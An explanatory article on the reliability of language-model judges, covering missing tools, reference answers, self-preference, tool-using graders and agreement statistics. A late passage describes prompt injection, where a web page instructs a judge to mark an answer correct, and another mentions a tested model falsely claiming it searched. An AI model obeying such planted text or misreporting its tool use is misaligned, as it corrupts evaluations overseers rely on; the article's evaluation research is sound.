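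Changing the record's wording to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't solve the problem. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. The warning also brought back false alarms, in which a judge reported a newer document as a replacement when it had only updated the older one.

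Shah and colleagues tested only this kind of record, but a test log can have similar gaps. Suppose a program has 40 tests, three of which never start, and the log lists only the 37 that passed. A judge that treats the log as complete will accept the program, even if the judge also has the full list of tests and could have identified the three missing ones.

### What a judge does when it can't check

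A judge model usually returns a verdict even when it lacks the evidence for one. The verdict then depends on what the model learned in training, how plausible the answer seems and how it is written.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people graded the 1,200 responses. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. Unless a judge has the solution and can compare the figures, it has to know the accounting method and do the calculation.

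The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human graders when it had to choose the correct response from a pair. The figures are Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Questions | No reference answer | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

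Without a reference answer, GPT-4o was much worse at judging answers to questions it had got wrong itself. Using its own wrong answer as the reference lowered agreement further, while a human-written reference restored most of it. With a human-written reference, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better than GPT-4o could without one.

Current models would get more of the questions right than these older judges did, but better reasoning doesn't give a judge knowledge of what happened after its training ended. For a question about last week's news, a judge without a reference answer or web access lacks the correct answer, much as GPT-4o did on the questions it got wrong.

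But the reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked the answers GPT-4 wrote for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references the researchers had deliberately made wrong. GPT-4o's own answers worked nearly as well as human-written ones (0.61) once people had confirmed they were correct. Evaluators can therefore save some work by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own.

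A judge may also overrule a correct reference because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges by replacing reference answers and telling the judges to grade against the reference provided. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either a random person or another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement on FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts.

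| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% → 64.3% | 98.0% → 89.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.1% | 100% → 99.7% |

The drop was especially large when the answer matched the new reference, which means the judges often rejected answers that were correct by the standard they had been told to use. The plausible replacements are probably closer to real changes, such as a new person taking over an office, so GPT-4o's fall of about 8 points is a better guide than its fall of 33. GPT-5 was much less affected, which suggests the problem is smaller with newer judges.

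Changing the instructions helped only partly. A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on random replacements from 32.8 to 21.5 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop slightly, to 35.0. The drop was smaller for facts that change quickly, perhaps because judges are less confident about them. A stored share price may therefore be fairly safe from this error, while the risk is probably greater when a long-stable fact has just changed.

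Outdated knowledge can also make a judge too generous. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses questions about dated events to estimate when models' training data ends. One question is when George Foreman died, which was in March 2025. The paper warns that a judge with older information could find the reply that Foreman was still alive in 2025 plausible and give it a high score.

Recent subject matter doesn't always make grading harder, though. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, a judge and a legal expert agreed most on questions about amendments made after the models' training cutoff (kappa 0.821). They agreed less on answers written from memory or with web search (0.593 to 0.639) than on answers based on curated documents (0.733 to 0.805). The comparison covers only 192 answers and doesn't show what caused the difference.

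When judges make mistakes, they often accept wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) examined small models as judges of mathematics and general reasoning, and found that 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. That share depends partly on how many wrong answers the judges saw, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

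Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured answers that were longer, better formatted or free of expressions of uncertainty. The last preference is a particular problem when the model under test has no web access, because a judge that can't check a share price may prefer a guess given without a warning to an honest answer that includes one. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, models acting as judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, and that the difference was especially large without a human-written reference.

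### GDPval and its automated grader

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, the models had tools that the automated grader lacked. The benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average and require products such as spreadsheets, slide decks, design files and videos.

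The team gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter with extra software libraries installed. They tested Claude through its consumer interface to include a new feature for creating and analysing files. The models could therefore look up facts and produce finished files, but they didn't all have the same tools.

The main results come from professionals, who compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. As a cheaper alternative, OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It could inspect files and run Python, but had no internet access and couldn't run other programming languages.

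OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks (5.5%) as ungradable because of the grader's limitations. Some, such as finding and downloading music online, required internet access. The 12 also include three of the released set's five software developer tasks, because testing those three properly required other languages and additional downloads.

The grader had two further limitations that web search would not fix. It lacked some fonts, so certain human-made documents looked different than they would on a computer with those fonts. It also had limited ability to transcribe speech and handled other sounds poorly.

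On the remaining tasks, the grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures include half credit for cases where one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Despite its missing tools, the grader came within about five points of the rate at which experts agreed with each other, but that rate was modest. Graders can disagree about layout, style and relevance even when they can all check the facts.

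The missing tools may not be the main reason for the five-point gap. The grader agreed less with experts when judging work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models favour their own answers. Agreement was also lower for capable models in general, because their work is harder to tell apart from a professional's.

A grader may be able to handle a task but not check every fact in it. Suppose two market reports give different figures for last month's average rent, and the correct figure isn't in the prompt or its attached files. The grader can compare the reports' structure and calculations, but it has to guess which figure is correct.

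A grader can also return a score for a task that it isn't equipped to grade. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, which documents an independent version of the test, describes a run in which OpenAI's grader scored 219 of the 220 tasks and timed out on the other. If the list of 12 ungradable tasks hadn't changed, the grader must have scored at least 11 of them. Anyone using these scores should check which tasks they include.

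### Limits of hosted graders

OpenAI has also offered graders that developers can configure for their own tests. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, those that run Python code have no network access, a two-minute time limit and a fixed set of packages. They can check a calculation or run a short test, but they can't open a cited page or download a missing library.

The graders that use a judge model have settings for the model, its instructions and the range of scores, but none for adding tools such as search. The available judges are versions dated from July 2024 to April 2025, so they have no information about events in 2026 unless the developer supplies it. *Azure OpenAI graders* describes similar options on Microsoft's platform.

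Developers can work around some of these limits by storing reference answers, or the text of relevant web pages, with each question. They can also give the grader a list of the tested model's tool calls, so it can detect when the model falsely claims to have searched.

OpenAI is withdrawing these services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October 2026, and the evaluation dashboard and API are planned to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI also plans to remove GPT-5, the model behind the GDPval grader, from its API on 11 December. Evaluators who switch to a different judge will have to compare it with human graders again, because the agreement measured with GPT-5 may not hold for its replacement.

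## What changes when the grader can search and run code

A judge model with tools can collect evidence that didn't come with the question. If a response gives yesterday's closing price, the judge can look it up, and if a response contains a program, the judge can run it. OpenAI's GDPval grader had some of these tools but couldn't browse the web. Tools also introduce new errors, because the judge can choose an unsuitable tool, misread a result or use an unreliable web page. Most of the detailed experiments date from 2025 and used judges that newer models have surpassed, so their exact scores matter less now than why tools helped or failed.

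### How the Cambridge and Apple system works

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, describe a system from the University of Cambridge and Apple that chooses the better of two responses to a prompt. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each response and answers questions about it, such as whether running code might help and how likely a web search is to help, from 0 to 5. The answers determine which tools to run.
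2. Each selected tool examines each response. The system has a fact check, a code check and an arithmetic check.
3. A language model receives the prompt, both responses and the tools' findings, and chooses a winner.
4. If no tool seems useful, the system skips the tools and an ordinary judge decides. If tools seem useful for only one of the two responses, the system chooses at random between using them and falling back on the ordinary judge.

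The fact check adapts SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE splits a long answer into individual facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. It then drops the facts that are irrelevant to the question and searches the web for evidence about the rest. The rewriting matters because a search for "it has eight storeys" won't find useful evidence unless "it" is replaced with "the Leaning Tower of Pisa".

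The Cambridge and Apple version keeps the irrelevant facts and weighs their importance in the final step. By default, it runs up to three searches per fact. A language model then judges whether the results support the fact, and the system marks it with a tick or a cross. The system doesn't check whether the web pages are accurate, so it can mark an error with a tick if many websites repeat it.

For the code check, OpenAI's code interpreter writes tests for the program, runs them and draws a conclusion. Only that conclusion reaches the final step. The arithmetic check uses the same interpreter with different instructions. The team added the arithmetic check after the code check didn't work well on mathematics in early trials.

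### Results on facts, programs and arithmetic

The table shows how often judges picked the response the dataset labels as better, so guessing would score 50%. The simple judge only has to name the better response. The Arena-Hard judge, from the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, has much longer instructions and writes its own answer before comparing the two responses.

| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
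|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (100 pairs) | Simple, GPT-4o | 63% | 81% |
| | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programs (310 pairs) | Simple, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems (483 pairs) | Simple, GPT-4o | 75% | 93% |
| | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 88% | 93% |

For the factual test, GPT-4o mini wrote two long answers to each question, and the researchers planted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, in one of them. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the tower has nine storeys in the faulty answer and eight in the other.

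Both rows describe nearly the same tool-using system, because the team reused the same tool runs and the system fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of these pairs. The system scored about 80% in both rows, so search appears to have helped the simple judge far more than the Arena-Hard judge because the simple judge started lower. Better instructions alone added 15 points, almost as much as search. The Arena-Hard judge's two-point gain is two pairs out of 100, which is too few to show that search helped it.

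Three human annotators also compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they chose a winner, they picked the answer without planted errors 77% of the time.

Even a fairly accurate fact check can favour the wrong answer when the answers are long. Suppose two answers contain 20 facts each, one of them has a single planted error, and the check judges each fact correctly 95% of the time. On average, it will flag 1.9 facts as false in the faulty answer and 1.0 in the correct one, so the correct answer can easily end up with more flags by chance.

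The hard programs come from the competition level of APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each pair contains a correct solution from the dataset and a GPT-4 program that failed. Judges without tools picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance.

This may be because every correct program came from the dataset and every wrong one from GPT-4, so the two differed slightly in style as well as correctness. The judges were also GPT models, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that they may have shown the known bias of models towards their own text. If so, the Arena-Hard judge's 38% is a poor measure of how well it can read code, and part of its 34-point gain came from overcoming a preference for GPT-4's style. Comparing the 72% with the 50% expected from guessing gives a more cautious estimate of 22 points. A cleaner test would take both programs in each pair from the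 same model.

The judge with tools still chose a faulty program in more than a quarter of the pairs, because it had to write its own tests. APPS comes with unit tests. An evaluator who has such tests should run them and use a judge only for qualities they don't cover, such as readability.

The results on mathematics conflict. In one test, the team took 116 school math word problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and paired each stored answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. Tools helped some judges, but the tool-using system reached only about 56% accuracy, and the Arena-Hard judge did better without tools than any judge did with them. With 116 pairs, sampling error is about nine points either way, so 56% isn't clearly better than guessing.

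One of these problems shows why a code interpreter may not help. Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree, which then earns him $7.50 a year after costs, and the question is how many years pass before he starts earning money. Both responses correctly calculate that he recovers the $90 after 12 years. One answers 12, and the other answers 13 because he makes his first profit in the following year. The dataset counts 13 as correct. Running the calculation confirms the arithmetic in both responses but doesn't settle how to read the question.

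On the 483 problems of RewardMATH, by contrast, tools raised the accuracy of both GPT-4o judges to about 93%. Each pair of solutions contained a correct one and a wrong one drawn at random from nine. The two tests probably differ partly because of how their problems were selected. The GSM8K set contains only problems that GPT-4o got wrong, so a GPT-4o judge was likely to repeat the same misunderstanding with or without an interpreter.

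### Where the tools failed

Tools made judges worse at comparing simple programs. On pairs from HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, judges using GPT-4-class models were right more than 97% of the time without tools. With tools, their accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code interpreter added noise. A judge that is already right 97% of the time can gain at most three points from running the code, but it can lose more than that if badly written tests mislead it.

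Whether tools help overall depends on the mix of tasks. If they add 34 points on hard programs and subtract nine on easy ones, they raise the average only when hard programs make up more than about 21% of the pairs. With the more cautious estimate of a 22-point gain, the threshold rises to 29%.

The team also tried the system on 1,554 pairs of general chat and safety responses, where its tools were rarely relevant. It fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of them, and agreement dropped by about two points at worst. The researchers then inspected 30 pairs from this set in which the system had used tools and chosen the wrong response:

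- In nine of the 30, it had used the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when the better response was the refusal.
- In 18, the ordinary judge was wrong as well, so the tools had failed to fix an existing weakness. Six of these also involved the wrong tool.

The two groups overlap and together cover 21 of the 30 errors. The other nine had various causes. The ordinary judge also failed on 18 of these 30 pairs, so tools can have turned a right verdict into a wrong one in at most 12. All 30 errors come from general chat and safety prompts, so they don't explain the failures on GSM8K or HumanEval.

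To test whether the rest of their system was necessary, Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter through OpenAI's API, without the step that selects tools or the special instructions for each check. Its judgments didn't notably improve on any of four datasets. With the Arena-Hard instructions, GPT-4o often stopped following the required output format once it had tools, which left some pairs without a usable verdict. Giving a judge tools without other changes may therefore make it less reliable.

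### Training a judge to run code

Smaller open-weight models had the same difficulty. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 judges a code interpreter and then trained a version, TIR-Judge, to use it. The table shows how often each judge picked the better of two responses. PPE Correctness contains mostly questions with checkable answers, IFBench tests whether responses follow instructions, and CodeJudgeBench compares programs.

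| Judge (8 billion parameters) | PPE Correctness | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no tools | 65.5% | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 with a code interpreter | 65.7% | 52.5% | 54.9% |
| TIR-Judge | 75.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Without training, giving the judge the interpreter made almost no difference on PPE Correctness and lowered the other two scores by six to nine points. The training used reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples. A correct verdict received the full reward only if the output had the right format and any code ran without errors in at most three calls. Other correct verdicts received a tenth of the reward. For safety and general chat prompts, the full reward also required the judge not to use the interpreter, to discourage tool use on unsuitable tasks.

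These gains could have come from training alone, so the team trained another judge on the same data with the interpreter switched off. The judge with the interpreter did better on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse on chat and safety. This is good evidence that running code itself helped, but only on tasks with something to compute.

Running code helps a grader with tasks such as counting letters. One prompt required a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and containing at least 40 Os. Qwen3 without tools counted 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second. It judged that both had failed, then chose the second, partly on the grounds that 20 was more than 23. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 Os and found lower-case letters in the second response. It correctly chose the first.

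A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness when Xu and colleagues gave it a code interpreter without any special training. But its score on RewardBench, a broader set that includes chat and safety, fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. Judges from late 2026 are probably better at deciding when to run code, but an evaluator can easily check whether the interpreter helps by grading the same sample with and without it.

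### OpenAI's web-enabled factuality grader

A grader can use web search to check facts that running code can't establish, such as the date of birth in a biography. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's answers, OpenAI used a judge model with web access. The judge extracted factual claims from responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and then identified major and minor errors.

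By the grader's count, gpt-5-thinking's claims contained errors 65% less often than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error. The second figure matters more to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, because one major error can spoil a response with dozens of correct claims.

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims it had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more genuine errors than the people did, which it took as support for using the grader.

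That reading is plausible, since checking dozens of claims is tedious and people overlook things. Suppose that the grader and the people are both right in the 75% of cases where they agree, and that the grader is right in 60% of the rest. The grader would then be right 90% of the time (75 + 15) and the people 85% (75 + 10). But OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader was right when they disagreed, and it is generous to assume that both are right whenever they agree, because a person and a grader that rely on the same mistaken web page will agree on a wrong verdict.

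The comparison also covers only claims that the grader extracted. If the grader missed a false claim, nobody assessed it, and the 75% doesn't reflect the omission. A better check would have people extract claims from a sample of responses themselves and count how many the grader missed.

OpenAI describes a separate procedure for LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that ask for detailed answers about topics or people. First, o3 lists all the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. It then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full response, and uses its browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. It can choose "unsure" instead of guessing when it finds no evidence. The procedure resembles SAFE, but the browsing model decides what to look up. The 75% agreement figure is for the grader used on ChatGPT prompts and doesn't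 measure the reliability of this procedure.

In this procedure, OpenAI used o3 to grade o3's own answers, which may have biased the grades in o3's favour. Gpt-5-thinking still had far fewer errors than o3, so if there was such a bias, the real improvement was larger than OpenAI reported.

### Judges that open cited pages

Some tasks have no fixed answer, such as finding five pieces of furniture in a shop's current catalogue within a budget. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) contains 130 tasks that require extensive web research, and many of their answers change over time. Each task has its own judge, a Python script that calls a language model (o4-mini) to extract statements from the answer and check them against the pages the answer cites.

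The script breaks the task into a tree of yes-or-no checks, with 50 nodes on average and 603 in the largest tree. Some checks are critical, and failing one gives the whole branch a score of zero. The others earn partial credit. An answer to the furniture task that finds three suitable items out of five scores 0.6 if it meets the budget and zero if it doesn't. An item counts only if it passes all its own checks, which can include whether the cited page supports the stated price.

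To test the judges, a person repeated 720 of their checks, drawn from two answers to each of 15 tasks. The person and the judges disagreed on 35, or about 5%. A developer of the judges then reviewed these cases with the person:

| Cause of the disagreement | Checks |
|---|---|
| The person made a mistake | 27 |
| The page hid the relevant text in a collapsed section, so the judge never received it | 4 |
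| The judge was too strict or too lenient | 3 |
| Two cited pages gave different years | 1 |

Excluding the human mistakes and the conflicting pages, the judge made seven errors in 720 checks, an accuracy of 99%. The person made almost four times as many, which makes OpenAI's reading of its own disagreements more believable. However, the review covered only the checks where the person and the judge disagreed, so it couldn't find mistakes they shared. The reviewer had also helped develop such judges and may have favored them.

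Four of the seven errors came from the software that fetched the pages, so a better model would have made the same mistakes with the same page text. The judge accepted the year 2016 because one cited page supported it, although the other page gave 2017. It was checking whether the answer had a source, which doesn't guarantee that the source is correct.

To reach this accuracy, people also spent more than 1,000 hours building the tasks and scripts, so the judges didn't have to work out what to check. The 99% figure doesn't apply to a judge that must plan its own checks for an unfamiliar question, which is a harder job.

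### Judges that run web pages

A grader can't always tell from a web page's code whether its buttons work, so *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs the page first. The benchmark has 1,825 requests for web pages, games and other visual programs. Software opens each result in a browser and interacts with it, taking screenshots before, during and after. A judge model then scores the code and screenshots against a ten-item checklist.

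Experienced web developers scored the work of six models on 280 of the requests. The team then measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked pairs of results in the same order as the developers.

| Evidence | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| Answer with code, no screenshots | 79.1% |
| Answer with code and one screenshot | 87.1% |
| Answer with code and three screenshots | 91.0% |
| Screenshots only | 74.9% |

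The judge did best with both the code and the screenshots. Replacing the screenshots with written descriptions gave only 81.7%, so most of the benefit came from letting the judge see the page. Weaker judges may gain less. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 71.3% with three screenshots, but *ArtifactsBench* lists two scores for it without screenshots (61.8% and 72.4%), so it isn't clear whether they helped that model.

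Three screenshots can also miss faults that appear only after a long series of actions. For example, they would not show the jumping fault in Cookie-Bench's game if the software never reached the gap. A judge that operates the browser itself could in principle keep playing until it found the fault.

A judge that could click through web pages did poorly in *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which tested judges on 654 pairs of pages. It planned a set of checks, used the model UI-TARS-1.5 to carry them out on each page, and summarised the results. It scored each page separately and matched the experts' preferences on 60.6% of the pairs. GPT-4.1, working from the code and one screenshot, matched them on 60.9% when it scored the pages separately and 70.3% when it compared them directly. People who compared the pages directly matched them on 84.6%.

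A second experiment helps explain the result. The team gave the judges 502 specific features to check, such as whether a button did what it should. When the browser judge marked a feature as working, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4.1 reading only the code. But the browser judge recognised 70% of the working features, while GPT-4.1 recognised 90%. The browser judge sometimes failed to operate the page and marked working features as broken, while GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted code that looked right but didn't work. Overall, each was correct on 75.1% of the features.

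Combining the two judges, which made different mistakes, raised agreement with the experts only slightly. The team counted an interactive feature as working if either judge accepted it, which reduces wrongful rejections but lets through more broken features. Agreement rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, gains of eight or nine pairs.

The results may differ from those of ArtifactsBench because ArtifactsBench used ordinary automation software to operate the page and the judge only interpreted the output, while the WebDevJudge system used a model for both. The benchmarks also use different tasks and measure agreement differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. By late 2026 models operate browsers far better than UI-TARS-1.5 did, so judges should wrongly reject fewer working features.

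### A comparison from 2026

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) compared five judges that carry out explicit checks with three that only reason in text. Some of the five use tools such as code execution, while others combine several separate assessments of a response. The survey found that the five did not uniformly outperform the three.

On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs with subtle errors, TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the best text-only judge scored 73.9%. The other four judges with checks scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three text-only judges. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the survey lists TIR-Judge at 66.7%, one point behind the best text-only judge. But Xu and colleagues report 72.0% for the version of TIR-Judge whose other two scores match the survey's, and with that score it would lead on JudgeBench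 as well.

These comparisons provide little evidence about web search. Most of the judges are small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they differ in training as well as in tools. You, Cai and colleagues note that fixed pairs of responses only partly test a judge's ability to seek evidence, because a judge can assess many of these pairs from the text alone. The survey calls for dedicated tests of when seeking evidence makes verdicts more reliable.

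Evidence from the web can also mislead a judge in ways that are hard to notice. If a search returns weak evidence or the judge checks the wrong claim, the verdict still cites sources and looks well supported. A web page can even contain text written to manipulate the judge, such as an instruction to mark the answer correct. This attack is known as prompt injection. You, Cai and colleagues recommend limiting what a judge's tools can do, setting explicit rules for when the judge should stop searching, and passing cases to people when automated checks can't settle them.

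## How missing tools distort agreement between graders and people

Evaluators usually decide whether to trust a judge model by comparing its verdicts with people's. If the judge lacks a tool, its guesses on items it can't check may lower agreement and make it look worse than it is on the items it can check. But if the people didn't check the facts either, the judge may look better than it is. How visible these distortions are depends on which agreement statistic evaluators use.

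### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with a perfect grader 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

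To find P_e for pass-or-fail verdicts, multiply the two graders' pass rates, multiply their fail rates, and add the results.

The two statistics can give very different impressions. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Apple for agents that work with images and tools. A language model plays the agent's user, and a "user judge" decides whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. The table compares the judge's verdicts on 100 conversations with a human annotator's.

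| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person passes** | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| **Person fails** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The judge and the annotator agreed on 77 of the 100 conversations. They would have agreed on 73.2% by chance (0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21), so kappa is only 0.142. A judge that passed every conversation would have reached 90% agreement and a kappa of zero. The user judge is meant to find failures, but it caught four out of ten and wrongly failed 17 conversations that the annotator had passed. These figures are rough because they rest on only ten failures and one annotator.

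Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In the same benchmark, a separate judge decides whether the agent completed its task. Ma and colleagues tried several models as this judge and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen 3.5-397B had similar kappas, 0.709 and 0.741, but Claude rejected 27% of the successful attempts and accepted 4% of the failed ones, while Qwen rejected 7% and accepted 18%. Overall, the experts passed 44% of the attempts, Claude 34% and Qwen 51%.

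Overall kappa can also be well above zero when the judge does no better than chance on a group of items. Suppose a model without search gets 90 of 100 ordinary questions right, but only 10 of 100 questions about current events. The judge can't assess any individual answer, but it knows that such models usually fail on current events. It therefore accepts a random 90 of the ordinary answers and a random 10 of the others. Kappa is zero within each group. Over all 200 answers, though, the judge is right 82% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64.

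Real results show a milder version of this effect. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, Krumdick and colleagues measured an overall kappa of 0.48. Kappa was 0.46 on the questions GPT-4o could answer itself and 0.21 on those it couldn't. The overall figure is higher than either, so readers who saw only that figure wouldn't know that agreement was much lower on the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer.

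### Rank correlation between systems

Many evaluators care less about individual verdicts than about which system is better. They have the judge and the people each produce a ranking, then measure how similar the rankings are. Kendall's tau does this by looking at every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Six systems form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers tau from 1 to 0.87. Spearman's correlation, a common alternative, compares the systems' positions in the two rankings and has the same range.

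A judge that disagrees with people on many items can still rank systems much as they do, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but evaluators can't assume that it will. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's kappa with the human votes was only 0.30, but its tau was 0.89, so it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 15 pairs in the opposite order. Before the study, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but they found 0.67.

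Rank correlation also does not measure the size of a judge's errors. *FindLink* (2026), a study of how well models assess scientific connections, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.928 between human and judge scores for 12 systems. Yet on a scale from 0 to 5, human reviewers gave one system, Hunyuan-7B, 3.48 and the judge gave it 2.25.

Ordinary correlation between scores has the same weakness, because a judge that scores every answer too low by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores, but a kappa of 0.45.

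### Agreement as a mixture

A missing tool divides a benchmark into items the judge can check and items it can't. Let f be the share it can't check, A₀ its agreement with people on the items it can check, and A₁ its agreement on the rest. Overall agreement is then:

A = (1 − f)·A₀ + f·A₁

Suppose a judge can't check 20% of the items and agrees with people on 80% of the others. If it guesses on the items it can't check, it agrees with people on half of them, and overall agreement is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. A judge can also do worse than guessing, as one GPT-4o judge did when it was 38% accurate on hard programs it couldn't run. If the judge in this example agreed with people on only 38% of the items it can't check, overall agreement would fall to 71.6%.

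The formula also shows that judges with different problems can have the same overall agreement. A figure of 74% could come from the judge just described or from one that agrees with people on 74% of the items in each group. The first judge needs a search engine or a code interpreter, but a tool may do little for the second, whose problem might be unclear instructions or a subjective task.

Removing the items the judge can't check restores agreement to 80%, but only on the easier items that remain. Evaluators who use the judge on the full benchmark should still expect 74%. The effect is small when few items are affected. For example, OpenAI left 12 of GDPval's 220 tasks out of its 65.7% agreement figure. If its grader had guessed on those tasks, agreement would have been about 65%.

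### How guessing reverses a ranking

When a judge guesses at random on items it can't check, it erases the lead of a system that is better on those items, even though the guesses favour neither system. Suppose system X has a search engine and system Y doesn't. X wins 45% of ordinary comparisons and 80% of those that need a search, which make up 30% of the total. The table shows X's win rate according to three judges, all of which are right on the ordinary comparisons.

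| Judge | X wins, ordinary (70%) | X wins, search needed (30%) | X wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every answer | 45% | 80% | 55.5% |
| Flips a coin when it can't check | 45% | 50% | 46.5% |
| Favours fluent inventions when it can't check | 45% | 30% | 40.5% |

X is the better system overall, but both judges that can't search rank Y higher. When a judge guesses at random on the comparisons that need search, the system that wins most of the ordinary comparisons always comes out ahead, however much better the other is at search. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the ranking. With 1,000 comparisons, sampling error is about three points either way, so the evaluators could report Y's lead as statistically significant.

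This can happen even when agreement is high. The coin-flipping judge is right on 85% of the comparisons. The judge that favours inventions can also be right on as many as 85%, but its estimate of X's win rate is six points further from the truth.

A similar reversal occurred in an experiment with questions about perovskites, a class of materials for solar cells. For *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Han, Zhou and Yuan used 755 questions about published research, such as what the median performance of a group of devices was. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records, so human grading mistakes couldn't affect the comparison.

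Six systems, all using the model Qwen3-14B, answered the questions. One answered from memory, four retrieved passages from papers in different ways, and one could also query the database in SQL, a language for retrieving and calculating with stored records. Judges graded the 4,530 answers under three conditions: with the computed answer, with the material the system had retrieved, or with only the question and the system's answer.

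| Judge | What it saw | Agreement with the computed answers | Kappa | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 99.4% | 0.982 | 1.00 |
| | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 0.87 |
| | Question and answer only | 84.9% | 0.557 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.73 |
| | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.226 | 0.33 |
| | Question and answer only | 55.2% | 0.087 | 0.07 |

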